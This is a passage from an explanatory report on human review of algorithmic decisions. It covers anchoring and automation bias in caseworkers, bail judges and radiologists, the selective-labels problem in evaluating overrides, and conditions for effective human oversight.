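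People may be no more gullible with machines than with other advisers. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Replacing the software with a senior colleague's recommendation might therefore leave much of the problem in place.

### Starting from the score

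A number that people see first can pull their judgement towards it even if it is worthless, an effect called anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked participants what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among participants who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

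Anchoring on a fraud score is harder to detect because a good score is evidence, and a reviewer should adjust her estimate towards it. Suppose a caseworker would put the chance of fraud at 20% from the bank statements alone. If she sees a score of 0.97 first, she may start there, lower her estimate as she reads, and stop at 60% because that already seems like a large correction. Some of the increase from 20% to 60% may be justified, but not the part that comes only from seeing the score first.

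The evidence that people anchor on risk scores is mixed. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked members of the public to predict whether offenders would be arrested again, and found that they did not anchor on the tool's predictions. But participants spent less than ten seconds on most cases, so they may have paid little attention to either the cases or the predictions. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied also moved only slightly towards the AI's estimates.

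A reviewer who forms an opinion first may still be swayed by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors tried repeatedly to diagnose rare blood diseases as they saw more of a language model's output. When the model's response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't help. The estimated odds ratio was 46, but its confidence interval ran from about 6 to nearly 5,900, so the study shows the direction of the effect but gives very little idea of its size.

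### Errors that fit a stereotype

Reviewers may accept a wrong output about one group of people and question the same output about another. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, call this selective adherence. In work published in 2023, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

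Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias, because participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This doesn't contradict the mammography results. The radiologists followed the AI's wrong suggestions, but nobody tested whether they would have followed a colleague's just as often.

In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. But when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They suggested that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That explanation is plausible,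 but the evidence is still weaker for officials than for the public.

Selective adherence could make the results of a fair system unfair. Suppose the benefits software wrongly flags 100 honest claimants from a minority and 100 from the majority. If caseworkers clear 40 of the minority claimants and 70 of the majority claimants, 60 minority claimants and 30 majority claimants lose their benefits. An audit of the software alone would find that it treated the two groups equally.

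In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen found a similar pattern in an online experiment about American defendants awaiting trial. When members of the public saw a risk assessment, they tended to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. They also judged the assessment's accuracy poorly.

### Can overseers correct a discriminatory system?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as job and loan applicants. To measure their actual performance, the researchers had each applicant add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money.

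The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict that performance. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out, which reduced measured accuracy from about 92% to 85% for lending and from 91% to 85% for hiring. These figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data.

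Finally, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw advice from a fair model and a third saw advice from a generic one. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told the professionals who saw the generic model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

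Despite the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the generic model than others were to follow the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but were still biased by nationality. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet the reviewers followed neither model closely. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the advice. That small influence was enough to reverse the gender bias. A high override rate is therefore not evidence that reviewers were removing the model's discrimination.

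Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the generic model more when it agreed with them. Their estimates only partly support this. The professionals' preferences did affect their choices, but no more with AI than without it.

People in the experiment earned money for choosing strong performers, not for treating applicants fairly. The generic model used gender and nationality because they helped it predict performance, so following it could be profitable. Employers often create the same conflict between performance and fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

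### Giving risk more weight

A score can change a decision without misleading the reviewer about the facts. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial must estimate the risk of releasing him and decide how much risk justifies locking him up. Advocates of risk assessments generally assume that the score improves the estimate and doesn't affect the second judgement.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested this assumption with 2,140 Americans recruited online. Participants made simulated decisions about pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements, with or without an algorithm's risk score. To separate participants' estimates of risk from their decisions, the researchers compared how likely they were to detain a defendant or refuse a loan at the same level of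 perceived risk. If the score only improved estimates, two people who both thought a borrower had a 30% chance of defaulting should have been equally willing to lend to him, even if only one of them had seen the score.

The risk assessment made participants' predictions more accurate, but in the loans experiment, those who saw it became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut government aid by 8.3%. In the detention experiment, those who saw it reacted more strongly as perceived risk rose, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. This increase is small, and it arises even when participants treat defendants with the same perceived risk alike regardless of race, because they rated Black defendants as riskier on average.

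These participants were not judges or loan officers, but Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison poorer defendants and less likely to imprison richer ones. The experiment couldn't distinguish a change in the judges' estimates of risk from a change in the weight they gave it.

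This fault is hard for a reviewer to notice because her file contains no mistake. A benefits caseworker might estimate the chance of fraud correctly and still refuse more people than the law intends, because the number at the top of her screen is about fraud and nothing on the screen measures hardship.

### Rejecting good advice

Most of the Joint Research Centre's professionals could have earned significantly more by following either model every time, but those with AI earned no more than those without it. The professionals with AI rejected a lot of good advice and accepted enough bad advice to make their choices discriminatory. The same group of reviewers can therefore show both faults.

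People are averse to using algorithms partly because they judge an algorithm's mistakes harshly. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. A caseworker who remembers one absurd flag may discount many later ones.

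Doctors may also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial that gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors had clung to their first impressions or asked the model poor questions, but they didn't test either explanation. The model dates from 2023, and the gap between the model alone and doctors using it might be larger with a newer one.

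*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which fault is likely to dominate. This matters because warning staff against one fault can encourage the other. If the office tells staff to distrust the software more, they may clear more honest claimants but also more dishonest ones.

### Rare errors and short reviews

People tend to miss things they seldom find. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

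The same could happen to a reviewer when the software improves. If it is wrong once in 200 cases and she reviews 20 an hour, she will see one error every ten hours on average, so she could approve everything for a whole working day and be right. Experiments on AI advice rarely reproduce such low rates. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, whereas ordinary screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women in a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews.

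In the invented benefits office, 85% of flags are wrong, so the rarity of errors can't explain why staff miss them. Staff might still act as though errors were rare if their manager had told them that the software classifies 95% of claims correctly.

Time pressure and complex tasks may also increase overreliance, according to older studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check. Some of this deference is a reasonable response to a shortage of time. If a proper check takes 25 minutes, the caseworker with 20 files an hour could check two of them but would then have ten minutes for the other 18. However sceptical she is, she has to accept the software's output for most of them or guess.

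Reviewers may also speed up without a quota. RSNA notes that the radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on. They may simply have got used to the screen, but reading faster leaves less time to notice that a suggestion doesn't match the image.

### The cost of an override

The EDPS warns that staff may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for overruling an AI that was correct, which suggests that this fear is reasonable.

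A reviewer with no bias towards software might uphold most flags to protect herself. Suppose a caseworker gets the same reprimand for paying a fraudulent claim as for refusing an honest one. Her managers trace every fraud to her, but they hear about only one wrongful refusal in ten because few people appeal. If she thinks the probability of fraud is p, her risk of a reprimand is p if she pays the claim and 0.1(1 − p) if she refuses it. Paying is safer for her only when p is below about 9%, so she would protect herself by refusing a claimant she thinks is 85% likely to be honest.

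These numbers are invented, and many caseworkers care more about claimants than about reprimands. But an outside observer who saw only this caseworker's decisions might diagnose automation bias and send her for training on it, even though she fully understood the software's weaknesses.

Being able to blame the software can also lead reviewers to favour the person being judged. Bail judges in the United States seem to have become more lenient in borderline cases when an algorithm recommended leniency, perhaps because they would not bear all the blame if the defendant committed another crime.

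Accountability does not always discourage overrides. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which making people socially accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. The difference may be that those people expected to justify any decision, while the caseworker has to justify only her disagreements with the software.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on software for long enough may become worse at the task itself. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

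The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients beforehand (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). Sánchez reports this as a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the doctors really had become worse at spotting adenomas, then in about one patient in 17 they would have found none where they would previously have found at least one.

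But the study was observational, so nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for three months. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed, such as staffing or the season. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but other differences could still explain it. The study also can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether the doctors had lost skill or were just concentrating less when the AI was off.

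Even if the loss is real, patients are not necessarily worse off when the AI is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, also reviewed by Sánchez, AI assistance raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss matters when the software fails or misses something, because the hospital then needs the doctor as a check. Benefits offices may face a related problem if new staff start after the software arrives and never learn to judge a claim without a score.

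### What training can reach

Expertise in the task seems to protect reviewers somewhat against wrong advice. In one study, the most experienced radiologists resisted it best. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias. Both studies were small. Experience takes years to build, so a short course on the software may not have the same effect.

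The evidence that courses about AI help reviewers catch errors is weaker. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases using a language model's suggestions. For some of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of the errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds.

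Training is more promising for selective adherence, if Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are right that awareness of discrimination protected the civil servants. It could also preserve skill if it includes regular practice without the software. Practice in which reviewers find out whether each override was right might reduce aversion. Training can't address the changed weighting of risk until somebody with authority in the organisation has decided how much risk staff should accept.

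The other causes come mainly from how the job is designed. The deployer decides whether staff see the score before the evidence, how many files they must finish per hour, how often they encounter a known error, and whether they must justify a refusal as well as a clearance.

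## What happens when judges, caseworkers and doctors override the system?

A judge or caseworker has more at stake than a participant in an experiment, and often knows things about the case that aren't in the software's data. But her overrides are much harder to evaluate, because her decision can prevent anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk assessment tool that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 900 of 1,000 defendants and detaining 100, and the judge overrides it by detaining 60 of the 900 and releasing 60 of the 100.

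| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Release | 60 | 15 |
| Release | Detain | 60 | Unknown |

The court can see how the 60 released defendants behaved. The judge was right to release 45 of them, who would otherwise have been jailed needlessly. The 60 defendants she detained could not miss a hearing or commit an offence outside, so nobody knows how many would have done so if released.

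Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Between 45 and 105 of the judge's 120 overrides were right, or 38% to 88%. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, so we can't tell from the court's records whether she does better than the tool. Looking at similar defendants she released doesn't answer the question either, because she may have detained these 60 for a reason missing from the records, such as a threat to a witness.

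Employers and benefits offices have the same problem. A hiring manager never sees how well the applicants she rejected would have done the job, and an office that refuses a claim may never learn whether the claimant was honest.

### The judges who beat the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, overriding it in 18% of cases overall.

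The judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants were assigned to them largely by chance and each judge saw a similar mix of people. If a lenient judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, those defendants' later behaviour shows how risky the whole group is, including the kind of people whom stricter judges detain. Where no judge released everybody, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

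They then compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate, because a judge who preferred to release more people could otherwise look less skilled than she was. If the tool had released the lowest-scoring 80% or so of defendants, an estimated 13.8% of those released would have missed court or been rearrested. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 17% would therefore have done about three percentage points worse than the tool.

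About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the remaining 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the *Review of Economic Studies* version of the paper. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than if they had picked defendants at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Without the chance assignment of judges, the court's records would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of them doing worse than the tool.

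The judges did a poor job of sorting defendants by risk. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. The researchers estimate that if the judges had released everybody, the rate would have been 14.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, a lower rate than among those released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but even then the judges would have sorted people no better than chance. Releasing everybody would still have raised the number of incidents from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

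The method depends on extending the line correctly and on judges pursuing the goal set by law, which is to release most people while preventing misconduct. A judge who cared mainly about violence might look unskilled only because she had a different aim. But the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. When the researchers relied less on extending the line, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

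### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts that the tool used. They also didn't get more time with the defendant, since judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used facts that the tool ignored. The report included a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's housing situation, and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted. To test whether this extra information helped, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the tool's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's imitation of them, so whatever else they considered was useful. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation,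 which suggests that the extra information mostly made them inconsistent.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, without any detectable fall in misconduct.

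Neither experience, a law degree nor past work as a prosecutor predicted which judges did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences were not just luck. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so a court could not use them to let only the top 10% override the system.

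### A trial with and without the score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The tool uses the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history to recommend either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

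| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who saw the recommendation moved slightly towards it, but the researchers found no significant change in how often the judges made errors. They counted it as an error to give a signature bond to someone who went on to commit a new offence, or to demand cash from someone who wouldn't have offended under a signature bond.

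The selective-labels problem prevents researchers from counting unnecessary demands for cash, but randomisation lets them measure how the tool changes that number. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, 700 of whom would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers don't know that the number is 700, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. They can count the defendants who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. If that count is 600 without the tool and 620 with it, they can conclude that the tool prevented 20 unnecessary demands for cash, even though they can't tell how many remain.

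The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but the researchers could still narrow down how it would have performed. When the judge and the tool agreed, the tool alone would have made the same decision, so those cases don't affect the comparison. When a judge gave a signature bond against the tool's advice, the outcome was observed. The only gap is the 7% to 9% of cases in which the judge demanded cash and the tool would not have. The researchers calculated a range for the tool's performance from the best and worst possible outcomes in those cases.

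Throughout that range, the tool alone made more unnecessary demands for cash than judges did without it. The judges were clearly preferable if an unnecessary demand is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, the data don't clearly favour either. Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts. These results come from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final analysis.

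The judges in Dane County seem to have done better against their tool than those in the mid-Atlantic city did against theirs, perhaps partly because the researchers made the comparisons differently. Dane County's tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who hadn't seen its advice demanded cash in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the tool's recommendations without adjusting for this harshness, which counted against it. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they compared only how well the judges and the tool told risky defendants from safe ones. Dane County's tool might have come closer to the judges if its threshold for recommending cash had been higher.

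The tool also seems to have been poor at ranking people. The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), shows that defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new offences, the tool's advice cut the share who got a signature bond from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with the tool committed new offences, compared with 27% in the group without it. The two groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

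Griffin and colleagues suspect that the bail decision itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave well under one type of bail and badly under another. If so, even a perfect tool and a perfect judge could have changed very little by choosing between the two types of bail.

### Sentences, and effects that fade

Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but with no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Yet judges were explicitly told that the tool was meant to lower the prison population, according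 to a summary of the study by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021).

Stevenson and Doleac avoided the selective-labels problem by testing whether crime and imprisonment changed overall, rather than whether each sentence was right. Their results therefore can't show which individual overrides were mistakes.

It isn't clear that the overrides should count as mistakes. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, for example by being lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because of their age. This would be an error if sentences existed only to prevent reoffending. But many people think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime, and a judge may legitimately consider that when sentencing. A bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city could not consider blame, because the law there let her consider only the risk of misconduct.

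Reviewers may also lose interest in a tool. An earlier version of Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia study reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studied Travis County, Texas, where a risk assessment policy took effect overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months, so the policy would have looked successful in a six-week study. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on courts and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

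### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

The most encouraging evidence about overrides comes from an American agency whose call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to send for investigation. The agency gave them a risk score calculated from official records, but for a time the software miscalculated some of the inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that the call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on their screen was wrong.

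The fault allowed the researchers to test how workers responded to wrong scores without knowing what later happened to each child. They only needed to know which scores the software had miscalculated. This avoided the problem that nobody could see what an investigation would have found in the cases that call workers screened out. However, a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular family, so the study shows that workers resisted faulty scores but doesn't establish that they made the right decision about each child.

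The workers could still see each family's correct history in the agency's data system. A worker had reason to doubt a score that implied earlier reports if the records showed none. If the fault had also corrupted the records, workers would have had much less information for judging the score, like the Dutch benefits staff who didn't know why a file had reached them.

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a similar tool in a randomised trial with American child protection workers. Children whose cases the workers assessed with the tool later had fewer injuries that needed hospital treatment. The workers achieved this by becoming better at picking out the children at greatest risk of harm, whatever score the tool had given, rather than by following the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that having the score let them concentrate more on other details of the allegation. Grimon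 and Mills's simulations indicated that letting the algorithm decide alone would have prevented less harm.

Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigates their families, so the researchers could measure harm in both groups without knowing whether each decision was right. The trial is one of the few in which people using a tool seem to have done better than either people or the tool would have done alone. But it tested only one tool and one way of working, and the researchers simulated the algorithm's results on its own rather than including a third group in the trial.

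### Managers who preferred their own candidates

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. After the firms introduced the test, new recruits stayed in the job about 15% longer.

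The researchers couldn't see how rejected applicants would have performed, so they compared managers rather than individual decisions. Managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall, according to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the result. If these managers had made exceptions because they noticed something valuable that the test missed, their hires should have been at least as good as everyone else's.

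Length of stay is a narrow measure, and a manager might reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after eight months to a mediocre one who stays for two years. But turnover is expensive in this kind of work, and employers tested applicants largely to prevent it.

### Doctors, guidelines and breast screening

Long before they had AI, doctors were overriding the recommendations in clinical guidelines, which work much like written rules. Angelova and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The study found that measurable differences in how patients responded to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

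Yet a study by Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. This may be because they know better when a guideline doesn't fit. If so, an expert's departure from a rule could be a good decision even though most departures are not. But doctors may just be more confident about breaking rules when they are the patient.

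The Swedish MASAI trial tested breast screening in which an AI's score determined how many radiologists read each woman's mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas, and they made the final decision about whom to call back.

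The selective-labels problem arises here too. A woman whose images look normal doesn't get a biopsy, so nobody knows straight away whether she has cancer. The researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening. *The Lancet* published the results in January 2026.

| | Ordinary screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
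| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers that screening found | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the group with AI. The difference in interval cancers between the groups could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI made these cancers more common by an unacceptable margin, and AI did not. So the kind of wrong AI suggestions that misled radiologists in small experiments don't seem to have done enough harm in the trial to outweigh the benefits of using AI.

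Women were assigned to the groups by chance, so the true number of cancers should have been about equal in both. The higher number of known cancers in the AI group therefore probably means that ordinary screening also missed some slow-growing cancers that hadn't caused symptoms within two years. A few of these might never have caused symptoms, and finding them would lead to unnecessary treatment.

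The AI both advised radiologists and decided how many of them would read each mammogram, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two roles. It also had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone. But it shows that a hospital can remove a large share of its human reading without finding fewer cancers, if the software directs the remaining reading to the right women. The result applies to one AI system in one national screening programme, and less experienced radiologists might not do as well.

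### What an override rate can show

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They were more likely rubber-stamping the profiles than checking them carefully and agreeing, because it is hard to believe that a short questionnaire could be right more than 99% of the time about something as uncertain as a person's chances of finding work. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

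This inference relies on a guess about the software's accuracy, which the override rate alone can't establish. A high rate is just as ambiguous. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who overrode more did worse, but Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between bail judges' skill and their override rates.

An overall override rate can also combine two very different patterns. In the mid-Atlantic city, where the rate was 18%, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain but only about one in eight of those to release. The difference matters because overrides that detain people raise concerns about unnecessary detention, while overrides that release them raise concerns about crime.

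Agreement with a recommendation doesn't prove deference to it either. In Dane County, judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they had seen it and 69.9% when they hadn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore accounted for only 5.6 percentage points of the agreement, which an auditor could not have known without a comparison group of judges who hadn't seen it.

Override rates may change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed. An office that measured good judgment by compliance with the tool would have recorded an improvement before each election.

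The way a tool presents its results also affects judges' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations from an algorithm in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) reports that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions even when the tool's prediction stayed the same.

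An override rate can be revealing when it stays almost the same but should have changed. American immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now made that recommendation much more often. Their supervisors also became more likely to overrule the officers' decisions to release.

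Suppose that before June 2017 the tool recommended releasing 20 people in every 100, and an officer agreed each time. If her judgment had not changed, she would have kept releasing those 20 after the tool stopped recommending release, and her override rate would have jumped. The actual rise was small, which suggests that many officers had been following the tool rather than assessing people themselves. But the new administration's policy may also have made officers stricter, so the figures alone can't separate deference to the tool from obedience to superiors.

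### What the successes have in common

Where human judgment seems to have helped, people had information that the software lacked or had got wrong. The call workers had the correct family history, the child protection workers had the details of the allegation, and the better bail judges made good use of notes that the tool didn't use. But the weaker judges had the same notes and used them badly. Whether extra information helps a reviewer decide better than the software depends on how well she separates the useful facts from the striking ones.

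The effect of review time is harder to assess. Cigna's doctors couldn't have read a file in 1.2 seconds, so reviewers clearly need some minimum amount of time. But the strong and weak bail judges worked in the same court with equally short hearings, so time doesn't explain the difference between them. In the MASAI trial, radiologists spent less time overall and found more cancers, because the AI directed second readings to the women most likely to need them.

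Laboratory studies that gave people feedback tended to show better results, but none of these field studies gave feedback to some reviewers and withheld it from others. Courts can't easily provide feedback, because the selective-labels problem limits what judges learn as well as what researchers can measure. Like the benefits caseworker, a bail judge may hear when she has been too lenient, but she never finds out which of the defendants she detained would have turned up for trial.

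## How can a human review be made to work?

A court can decide what a bail judge sees, when she sees it, how long she has to decide and whether anyone checks her work, even if it cannot tell her how good her decisions were. A benefits office has the same choices.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has the power to change the outcome (causal power), knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), controls her own attention and actions (self-control), and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions). They also hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the oversight.

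### Turning the four conditions into checks

The invented benefits office could check each condition without any special equipment.

| Condition | What the office could check |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Follow 50 clearances through to see whether the claimants got paid, and time how long it takes to clear a claim and to refuse one |
| Epistemic access | Give caseworkers old files with known mistakes and ask them to find the mistakes |
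| Self-control | Compare the hours that proper checks need with the hours available, and compare accuracy early and late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | List what earns a caseworker praise, a bonus or a reprimand |

Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that seem to give a reviewer influence but make no real difference. The override in Poland's job centres came close to being one, because some local managers, the EDPS reports, discouraged or prohibited staff from changing the software's profiles. An inspector who checked only that the software had an override button would have missed the problem.

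Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge condition into whether the reviewer has the right information, notices it, and interprets it correctly. Suppose a claimant's bank statements are in the file, but the caseworker doesn't notice them because they start on page 14. Moving them to page 1 would solve that, but it wouldn't help a caseworker who misinterprets them, for example by reading "loan repayment" and assuming the claimant is lying.

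Conflicting duties can undermine reviewers' intentions even when nobody is lazy or malicious. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must correct unfair scores and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can only correct unfairness by inviting people who look weaker on paper. An employer could avoid the conflict by giving the duties to different people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could also improve reviewers' intentions, but presents this as a possibility, not a tested result.

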